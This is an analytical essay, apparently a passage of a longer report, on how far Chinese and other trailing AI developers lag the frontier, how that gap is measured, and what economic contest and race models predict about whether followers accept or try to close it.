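# Do trailing AI developers accept a capability gap or try to close it?

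## Who is behind, by how much, and what they can choose

Developers train general-purpose AI models on very large amounts of text, code and images, and the models can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the strongest ones. The *frontier* is the most capable models at a given date, released or unreleased, and a frontier developer is a company whose models are at that level. A *trailing developer* is a company or national industry whose best general-purpose model is below the frontier. The *capability gap* is the distance between that model and the frontier.

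The capability gap has become a political matter because heads of leading AI companies have begun to argue for slowing frontier development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, proposed legislation to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). An agreement to slow down may preserve the gap, close it, or reverse it so that today's follower leads. A company content to be second loses little if the gap is preserved, but one that is spending all it can to catch up loses a great deal.

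### What makes one model more capable than another

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) after each batch of predictions. In the second stage, the developer trains it on narrower material: answers that people have rated, and tasks in mathematics or programming where a machine can check the result. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards and sells access to it. All of this takes computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each further step in capability requires a multiple of the computing power that the last one took.

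Computing power is also where American and Chinese developers differ most. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American stock of AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. China is better placed on staff, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there and a growing share of them stay to work.

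Data and methods are harder to measure. A company with many paying customers learns which requests its model fails on and can train on similar ones. Methods, such as better training recipes and more efficient designs, start as one company's secret and then spread through published papers, people who change jobs and the models themselves. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called *distillation*. For these reasons, a follower needs far less computing power to reach a given level of capability than the company that reached it first.

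A table of models by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives a rough idea of how much less computation a later model can need to match an earlier one. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4, and Epoch estimates that its training took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 with about one eighty-sixth as many. Some of the difference is probably due to inefficiency at xAI, because OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scores 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though that is still eleven times Moonshot's figure. Epoch marks both American estimates as speculative, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

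### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at or near the front, Meta is somewhat behind them, and the Chinese developers follow. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the publicly available models on this index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all have models in between.

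OpenAI's newest models are Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google's is Gemini Neon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, collected users' reactions to them at the end of November. One tester found that Neon solved problems that Fable 5.2 could not. The journalist Kelsey Piper preferred Google's models for running and interpreting an experiment, and Astra for writing prose. These reactions suggest that the order among the three American leaders depends on the task, but they are impressions, and Google employees had amplified many of the favourable ones.

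Who is behind also depends on the month. In the scores Epoch published in May 2026, the lead on its Capabilities Index changed several times between November 2025 and March 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) overtook GPT-5 (150.0) in November, and OpenAI retook the lead three weeks later with GPT-5.2 (153.7). Google regained it in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) and lost it in March to GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7). Epoch's margin of error around each score is about ten points wide, so a change that produced a lead of only 0.2 or 0.3 points is a tie.

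Among American companies, a trailing developer may be only weeks or a few months behind. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April 2026, about the level Claude Opus 4.6 reached two months earlier. Chinese developers are further back. 80,000 Hours puts their best models six and a half months behind the American ones.

The main Chinese developers besides Moonshot are Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models), DeepSeek and Alibaba. They are also close to one another. In Epoch's table, the best models that Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai released in April 2026 are within two points of each other. Most of these developers' models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters. The American leaders mostly sell access to closed models, whose parameters they don't release.

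The ranking of Chinese models changed considerably during 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and first in a contest for building attractive web pages. By the end of the year, its successor ranked behind models from all the leading American companies. Part of the drop came from new American models, and part came from tests that Artificial Analysis had added, on which Chinese models do worse. One of these tests measures how often a model invents facts.

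### The choices of a trailing developer

A company or country in this position has five broad options, some of which it can combine.

*Acceptance* is a decision to stay behind and either compete on something other than capability or use another developer's models. A trailing developer can compete on price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared costs on hacking tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older, have similar skill on such tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A developer can also compete on openness, because customers who have downloaded a model can run it privately and no supplier can take it away. Many buyers need only a model that is good enough for one fixed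 job, so the position of the frontier matters little to them.

*Parity* means having models about as capable as the frontier. To reach it, a follower has to improve faster than the leader for a time, either by outspending it or by learning from work the leader has already done. *Superiority* means having models clearly more capable than any rival's. Imitation stops helping once a company has drawn level, because there is nobody left to copy. A follower might still get there by *leapfrogging*, which means passing the leader with a new approach without first matching each of its steps.

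While a company is behind, an outsider can hardly tell whether it wants parity or superiority, because both require the same chips, hiring and speed. The difference still matters for agreements, because a developer that wants parity could sign one that leaves everyone level, while one that wants superiority would have to give up its goal.

*Leaving the field* means no longer training general-purpose models. The company's chips and engineers remain valuable and can be put to work for others. Mowshowitz thinks that SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, should probably give up and rent out its computing power. Leaving is harder to undo than accepting the gap, because a developer that has dismissed its researchers has to start over, while one that keeps a competent second-rank team can try again in two years.

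*Hindering the leader* means slowing the rival down rather than speeding up oneself. A company can lobby for rules that bind only the largest models, hire away key staff or sue. A government can also withhold materials, spy or sabotage. Supporting a slowdown counts too if it would restrict the leader more than the follower, which is one reason to check who endorses each proposal. Leaders also hinder followers, and American export controls on advanced chips are the clearest example.

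None of these choices is permanent. A developer that accepts a gap one year may be saving money to try to close it the next.

### Measuring a gap in points and in months

Two common measures of the gap between a trailing developer and the frontier are the difference between their scores on the same date, in points, and the time since the frontier was at the trailing developer's current level, in months.

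The two are connected. Write $F(t)$ for the frontier's score at time $t$, and $L$ for the follower's lag in months. The follower's score today is $F(t-L)$, so the gap in points is

$$G = F(t) - F(t-L),$$

which is simply the progress that the frontier made during the last $L$ months. If the frontier rises at a steady rate of $r$ points a year, then $G = r \times L/12$. At 15 points a year, a lag of four months is a gap of 5 points. At 30 points a year, the same four months are 10 points.

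This is why the measures diverge when progress speeds up. Suppose the pace doubles and the follower stays four months behind. It can truthfully say it has lost no ground, even though the gap in points has doubled. If it instead holds the gap at 5 points, its lag falls to two months and it appears to be catching up fast, though the leader's models are as far above its own as before.

Such a speed-up has occurred in at least one field. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete on their own doubled every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. With a doubling time of eight months, a developer four months ahead has models that can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as its follower's models can. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the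 same four-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.8.

The lag in months can also grow while capabilities stay the same. If every developer stopped today, the gap in points would stay fixed, but the lag would grow by a month every month, because it is counted from the date the frontier passed the follower's level. Points are therefore more useful for judging what the leader can do that the follower cannot. Months are more useful for estimating how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up, but only if the follower keeps up its speed without an advancing leader to learn from.

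Percentages are the worst of the common measures. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead over China at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage depends on where the scale starts and how its makers stretched it, and both are arbitrary. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 28% below Claude Fable 5.2 on the current Artificial Analysis index (47 against 65), but in the same season it is only 8% below on an older index from the same company (337 against 368), whose December values appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

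### What the measurements found

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated its calculation with only Chinese open-weight models and got nearly the same result for the period since July 2024. The table below lists the main estimates, including two from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026, and its second report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026) and a later one listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

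| Source | Models compared with the closed frontier | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Broad index | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Broad index | 4 months (8 points) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight models, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight models, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
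| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Five fields, some tests private | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Several fields, some tests private | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from differences in method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch's researchers found the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. To judge significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient standard. When they required its actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.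 The eight-point gap fits the six-month figure better, because it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. It derived these scores with a method used to analyze school exams. CAISI assumed that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta - \delta)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it cannot have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

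AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so by its estimates the gap in hacking had narrowed.

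Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in the same simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The two institutes also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. The best American models exploited an average of 20 of them to gain full control, while Kimi K3 did not gain full control with any.

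The engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose work HeadTopics summarised, estimates a smaller gap. He measures how old the first equally good closed model was on the day an open-weight model was released. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek's R1. But the gap is smallest on release day. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's had grown to 93 days because Kimi had not improved since that release. Epoch's estimate is an average over all days, so it includes the time between releases.

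Gaps that nobody has closed yet pose a similar difficulty. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model passing a given benchmark score and an open-weight model passing the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, which gives a gap of 4.3 months. The average can include only scores that an open-weight model has already passed, so a recent jump at the frontier does not affect it until an open-weight model has matched that jump. In July, AISI warned that the narrow gap it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps in hacking skill made by two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were some of the largest it had seen.

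The more careful estimates of the Chinese lag are fairly close, and about six months, give or take two, is a fair reading. It is much less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. The LessWrong analysis, which used broader tests, found that the gap had grown since January 2025, and Epoch's average lag rose slightly. Tom's Hardware expects a lag of nine months if American restrictions on chips and distillation remain effective.

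### What the measurements miss

Unreleased models are the largest blind spot. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and it notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. On the browser test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 41%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not put on general sale, scored 57%. Comparing only publicly available models would have missed almost half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best model tested. Chinese developers may also hold models back, and outsiders cannot tell how good those models are.

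Developers also tune models to the tests. DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro presented it as roughly equal to American models two months old, but CAISI put it eight months behind. The estimates differ because of the benchmarks. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, which are public and nearly solved, V4 Pro came within a few percentage points of GPT-5.5. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, and 46% to 79% on a partly private test of abstract puzzles. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private programming test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

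Part of the gap on private benchmarks may arise because outsiders run Chinese models badly. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use third-party hosts, and a faulty installation lowers the score. The LessWrong analysis acknowledges that this may inflate its figure for private benchmarks. Faulty installation probably explains little of the large gap that CAISI found in its private tests, because CAISI ran the models on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, and the gap may be even larger on everyday work, though that is only an informed guess.

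A lag in months also doesn't show how much of the follower's position depends on the leader. ChinaTalk compares China to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. It puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American companies closely. The estimate is rough, but if it is close to right, a small gap does not show that the follower could keep up the same speed alone or overtake the leader.

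Measuring the gap also does not settle how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that fear of China's other supposed advantages shapes this judgement more than benchmarks do.

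The measurements are least informative about intention. A developer that stays six months behind for two years may have chosen that position or tried everything to close the gap and failed, and its scores would be the same either way. A steady lag does not mean that a developer is idle. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch's index, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. Eleven months later, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, more than nine points above R1, yet the gap to the best OpenAI model had grown from about five points to nearly eight.

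A shrinking gap is also ambiguous, because the leader may have chosen to slow down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. To tell whether a trailing developer has accepted the gap or failed to close it, one has to look at what it does: whether it keeps buying chips and hiring researchers for its largest models, whether it tries again after a disappointing release, and whether it builds its products on a rival's model when its own falls short. Announcements are weaker evidence, since a company that needs investors will promise to catch up whatever it privately expects.

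## What theory predicts for a competitor that is behind

Economists have long studied competition between unequal rivals, mostly with lobbying, lawsuits and patents in mind. Their best-known result about followers is the *discouragement effect*, in which a competitor reduces its effort when it is so far behind that the effort is unlikely to be worthwhile. Models differ on the size of this effect. In some, the follower trims its budget, while in others, starting slightly late is enough to make it give up. Which prediction suits AI depends mostly on what the competitors stand to win and how a follower can narrow the gap.

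### One prize and two unequal rivals

In the simplest model, each side spends money once, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total. If the two sides spend $G_1$ and $G_2$, side 1 wins with probability

$$p_1 = \frac{G_1}{G_1+G_2}.$$

The loser of a contest doesn't get back the money it spent. Corchón's *The theory of contests* illustrates this with two political parties that buy advertising before an election.

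Suppose the prize is worth $V_1$ to side 1 and $V_2$ to side 2. Each side keeps adding money until one more dollar would raise its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. For side 1 this happens when $G_2V_1/(G_1+G_2)^2 = 1$, and for side 2 when $G_1V_2/(G_1+G_2)^2 = 1$. Together these conditions imply that the sides spend in proportion to what the prize is worth to them, and the amounts are

$$G_1 = \frac{V_1^2V_2}{(V_1+V_2)^2}, \qquad G_2 = \frac{V_1V_2^2}{(V_1+V_2)^2}.$$

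This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own spending. Some worked values:

| Value of the prize to leader / follower | Leader spends | Follower spends | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 100 / 80 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 44% |
| 100 / 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33% |
| 200 / 50 | 32 | 8 | 20% |

When the follower's value drops from 100 to 50, both sides spend less. The follower has less to gain, and the leader needs less to stay ahead. The follower still spends something, because if it spent nothing while the leader spent 22.2, its first dollar would bring in about $2.25 of expected winnings.

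The last row shows the discouragement effect most clearly. The prize is still worth 50 to the follower, but its value to the leader has doubled, and the follower cuts its spending from 11.1 to 8. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found the same pattern in a wider class of contests. Raising the prize's value to the underdog makes both sides try harder, while raising its value to the favourite makes the favourite try harder and the underdog ease off. For AI, this means that if a trailing government becomes convinced that frontier models are vital to its security, both it and the leader will spend more. If only the leader becomes convinced, the follower will spend less.

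But a trailing AI developer may want the prize as much as the leader does. Often it makes less progress per dollar, because it has fewer good chips or less experienced staff. Corchón also works out this case. If the prize is worth 100 to both sides and each of the follower's dollars counts half as much as the leader's, both sides spend 22.2 and the follower wins one time in three. They spend the same amount because the odds depend on the ratio of the two budgets. A 1% increase by either side shifts the odds equally far, so both have the same incentive to pay for it.

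If each of the follower's dollars counts only a ninth as much as the leader's, both sides spend 9, and the follower wins 10 on average, for a profit of 1. The follower gains almost nothing by competing, yet it spends as much as the leader. Heavy spending by a trailing developer is therefore poor evidence that it expects to win.

The formula also assumes that both sides can afford to spend as much as they want. China's AI companies earn far less than the American leaders, so a small Chinese research budget may reflect a lack of money rather than discouragement. More money would raise spending if the companies are short of funds, but not if they are discouraged.

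### More rivals, and a prize for coming second

Corchón proves that with three or more contenders, the weakest may make no effort at all, whereas with two it only eases off. Suppose two leaders each value the prize at 100. A third contender will compete only if it values the prize at more than 50. Against just one of these leaders, a contender that valued the prize at 50 would spend 11.1. With three equal leaders, the threshold rises to 67. The same thresholds apply when the weaker side values the prize fully but its dollars count for less. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues note in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (2013) that economists have used this result to explain why only a few of the groups with a stake in a policy lobby for it.

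Applied literally to AI, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as three roughly equal leaders, the result implies that any developer that achieves less than two thirds as much per dollar as they do should already have stopped competing. Yet Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were all still building general-purpose models in 2026. Either they achieve at least two thirds as much per dollar as the leaders or, more likely, they are not competing for one indivisible prize.

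If the contest also has a second prize, so that the winner gets 100 and the loser 40, the two sides are competing for the difference of 60, and equal rivals spend 15 each instead of 25. If the follower's dollars count half as much as the leader's, the second prize cuts the follower's spending from 22.2 to 13.3 but raises its expected profit from 11.1 to 46.7. A reward for coming second therefore gives a follower much more reason to stay in the market, but less reason to try to win it.

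From outside, an acceptance strategy would look roughly like years of steady investment at a level that never threatens the leader. Trailing AI developers can still earn money, because many customers will take a cheaper model that is good enough. How much they earn depends partly on the leader, which can take those customers by cutting the price of its older models.

### When a small head start ends the race

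Real competitors watch each other and adjust their spending, rather than spending once and waiting for the result. This can make a follower give up much sooner. The classic treatment is *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983).

Two firms compete for a patent worth $V$. Research costs $c$ per unit of time, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment, $\mu$, rises with the time it has already spent on research. At first $\mu V$ is less than $c$, so research loses money, but a firm tolerates the losses because $\mu V$ will later exceed $c$. Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that one firm alone would profit overall, but that two firms would both lose money if both persisted to the end.

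If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other never catches up, because both gain experience at the same rate. If both continue, the leader is the first to reach the point where it would break even against a rival that never quits. From then on the leader will stay, and the follower must leave because it still faces a loss. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the follower never starts, however small the head start is.

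The follower drops out even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of making one at any moment is nearly as good as the leader's. To stay in, it needs some prospect of becoming the favourite, not just a decent chance of winning. That requires leapfrogging the leader, and Fudenberg and colleagues examine two ways this can happen.

A firm that is behind can overtake the leader by luck if the race has several stages. Suppose the firms must first make a preliminary invention and then develop it. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first jumps ahead, and the old leader may quit. Depending on costs and odds, a follower in such a race drops out at once, competes until a certain date, or stays to the end. It may stop at a certain date because the leader keeps gaining experience and eventually has enough to carry on even if the follower makes the preliminary invention first.

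The other way is secrecy. In each period, a firm can take no steps, one step at a low cost, or two steps at more than double that cost, and it sees its rival's move only after the period ends. The first firm to complete the required number of steps wins. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and an exact tie is decided at random, with equal odds.

When two firms in a patent race are level and close to the finish, both run at full speed. If one is two or more steps behind, it drops out and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. A firm that is one step behind gambles. For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 5 and a double step costs 12, and the leader is one step from the finish while the follower is two. If the leader were certain to take a single step, the follower would take a double step and tie. If the leader were certain to take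 a double step, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on the faster pace. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. The leader takes a double step 76% of the time, the follower quits 86% of the time, and the follower's expected profit is zero.

A larger prize gives a firm that is two steps behind no reason to keep competing, because whatever it spends now, it will still be at least one step behind in the next period, where its position is worth nothing. A larger prize only lengthens the part of the race in which firms that are level or one step apart keep competing. Shortening the delay before firms see each other's moves makes a follower drop out at a smaller gap. If the leader could watch the follower continuously, any lead would be enough to make the follower quit.

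Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race between two unequal competitors in 1985. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added chance to each step and got a milder result. The leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. The follower reduces its effort as it falls further behind, but there is no definite point at which it drops out.

Much of this depends on the market being too small for two firms. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if both firms can profit from staying in, both will, and a head start deters neither. At present several AI developers sell models side by side, and nobody holds a patent on a level of capability. That could change if the computing bill for each further step grows faster than the second-best developer's revenue. Only one or two companies might then be able to recover their costs at the frontier, and the prediction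 that trailing firms drop out would start to apply to everyone else.

Secrecy matters in AI too, since companies use their best models internally before they sell them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible, and start to earn money and create risk, only after a delay. As in the patent race, such delays should keep followers trying, because a follower can hope to catch up before the leader reacts. But the leader's secrecy can also hurt the follower. If the follower thinks the gap is smaller than it is, it will spend money that it would have saved had it known.

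### When drawing level is worth little

Unlike a patent race, which ends when one firm gets the patent, most competition between AI developers continues from one model release to the next. Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues modelled this kind of step-by-step competition in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). In their model, a laggard has to match the leader before it can pass it, so a successful innovation at first only brings it level with the leader.

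How much parity is worth depends on how hard equals compete. Suppose a firm earns 100 when it is ahead and nothing when it is behind. If level firms compete gently and earn 40 each, a laggard gains 40 by drawing level, and a level firm gains 60 by moving ahead. If they undercut each other until they earn only 10 each, the laggard's gain falls to 10 and the level firm's rises to 90. Fierce competition therefore discourages laggards and spurs on firms that are level, which innovate to escape it. (The full model also counts the profits that a firm expects later, which softens the contrast, since a laggard that draws level can then go on to lead.)

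Aghion and colleagues tested this on British companies listed on the stock exchange between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and used profit margins to measure competition in each industry. Patenting rose with competition at first, then fell once competition was intense, forming an inverted U. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close to one another. These results fit the theory, but they are only indirect evidence that laggards get discouraged, because the study compared whole industries and didn't follow the research budgets of companies that fell behind.

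The American leaders in AI look like the level firms in this model. They keep overtaking one another, and none has eased its efforts. The outlook is worse for a trailing developer, because a company that reaches parity today joins a market with several equally good models, some of which anyone can download, and cannot expect to charge much. By this reasoning, a trailing developer motivated only by profit should be wary of spending money to reach parity unless it expects to pull ahead.

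Two things weaken this conclusion. Users don't treat models with the same scores as interchangeable, so equally capable developers don't have to compete purely on price. A government may also value parity apart from any profit, because its army gains far more from not facing an opponent with better tools than from the national champion's profit margins.

The model also assumes that a follower cannot leapfrog the leader. In AI, leapfrogging is possible in principle because a new training method can make part of the leader's experience obsolete. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, put its rivals months behind on the new method. If a trailing developer had found the method first, it would have been the favourite for those months. So far, followers have mostly adopted new methods quickly, which is catching up rather than leapfrogging.

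### Trading safety for speed

A follower can also try to narrow the gap by taking more risk. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the first well-known formal model of an AI race around this choice.

Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability* $c$, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of *safety* $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins if $e=0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if $e=1$.

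Suppose all capabilities are public and the second-best team is $\Delta$ behind. If the leader picks safety $s$ and wins, the follower can expect $s(1-e)$. To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, and its expected value is then about $s-\Delta$. Undercutting the leader pays whenever

$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

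The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to undercut it. That level is $s = \Delta/e$, or full safety if the lead is larger than $e$.

With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 raises that chance to 90%. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 lowers it to zero. A close follower is therefore more dangerous than a distant one, because it can win by giving up only a little safety, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to keep it from trying. A distant follower would have to accept so much risk that it prefers to let its rival succeed, unless its enmity is high enough.

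In this model, even a distant follower has something to lose by taking risks, because it has a share in the rival's success worth $1-e$. At $e=1$ that share is gone, and the follower will accept any risk that gives it a chance of winning. Its willingness to stay behind therefore depends on how well it expects to fare if the leader succeeds. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also points to the fear of falling behind as a source of unsafe choices.

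Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn between 0 and 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capability, even its own. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because weak teams cut corners on safety. If all capabilities are public, it is 42%, because even a strong team cuts corners when it sees a strong rival close behind. With five teams and public capabilities, it rises to 67%.

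Together with the patent race model, this implies that seeing a rival's progress makes a follower that is well behind more likely to give up, but makes a close race riskier. Whether better information about the gap would calm the race therefore depends on the size of the gap.

No team in the model can catch up in capability, which seriously limits its use for this question. Each team draws its capability once and keeps it. It cannot hire, buy chips or copy other teams, so it can try harder only by taking more risk. The model also has only one AI and one winner, and a losing team's careless work harms nobody. Developers in 2026 could hire, buy chips and copy each other, and unsafe AI systems from a company in fifth place could still do damage. The model is best read as an account of the last stretch before a decisive system, when teams have no time left to improve anything except speed.

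### A follower that copies

A newer model has almost the opposite emphasis. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has found. In its simplest form, the follower's speed is

$$a + \delta G,$$

where $a$ is the progress from its own research, $G$ is the gap to the leader, and $\delta$ is the share of that gap that it closes each month by copying. The wider the gap, the more there is to copy, and a follower that has drawn level has nothing to copy at all.

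If the leader moves at a steady speed $\nu$, the gap drifts towards the size at which both advance equally fast:

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}.$$

As a rough example, suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year on Epoch's index, or 1.25 points a month, and the follower stays 8 points behind, about the average gap for open-weight models in early 2026. At Gan's value for $\delta$ of 10.6% a month, copying gives the follower 0.85 points a month. To keep pace with the leader, its own research only has to supply the other 0.40 points, about a third of the total.

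Narrowing the gap takes much more computing power than holding it steady. If the follower doubles the pace of its own research, the gap roughly halves, settling at about 4 points. Gan assumes that doubling the pace takes four times as much computing power for research. To draw level, the follower has to do its own research as fast as the leader does, which takes nearly ten times the original amount. These figures mix an index with a parameter that Gan chose for a different scale, so only their general pattern is reliable. The pattern is that staying a fixed distance behind takes little computing power, getting closer takes much more, and drawing level takes about as much as leading.

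Overtaking the leader is harder still. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace when both have equally capable models, so it can overtake only a leader that has nearly stopped. Even if a leader with a six-month lead halts completely, it stays ahead for 12 months, because the follower has less and less to copy as it gets close.

ChinaTalk's estimate of how far China would lag without American companies to follow suggests that copying matters a great deal in practice. Gan's figure of 81% for copying's share of the follower's initial progress is calculated, not measured. It assumes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a lag of eight months instead, a simplified version of the calculation gives 58%. Leaders can also make copying harder. If they cut $\delta$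 in half, the resting gap doubles, even though the follower works as hard as before.

Gan's model doesn't explain why a follower picks a given level of research, because it fixes that level in advance. Cheap copying could raise or lower the level, since it makes followers more capable but also gives them a reason to let others pay for discoveries. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, studied two equal firms entering a growing market in which innovating and imitating cost different amounts. The firms either race to go first or wait for each other to do so, and waiting is more likely when future demand is uncertain. AI developers have hardly waited for each other, which suggests that the leaders expect to profit from being first even if others soon copy them. A developer already behind is more tempted to let others make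 the expensive mistakes.

### If AI speeds up AI research

So far the leader's progress has been steady. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work, would speed it up, because a better model would help its owner build the next one sooner.

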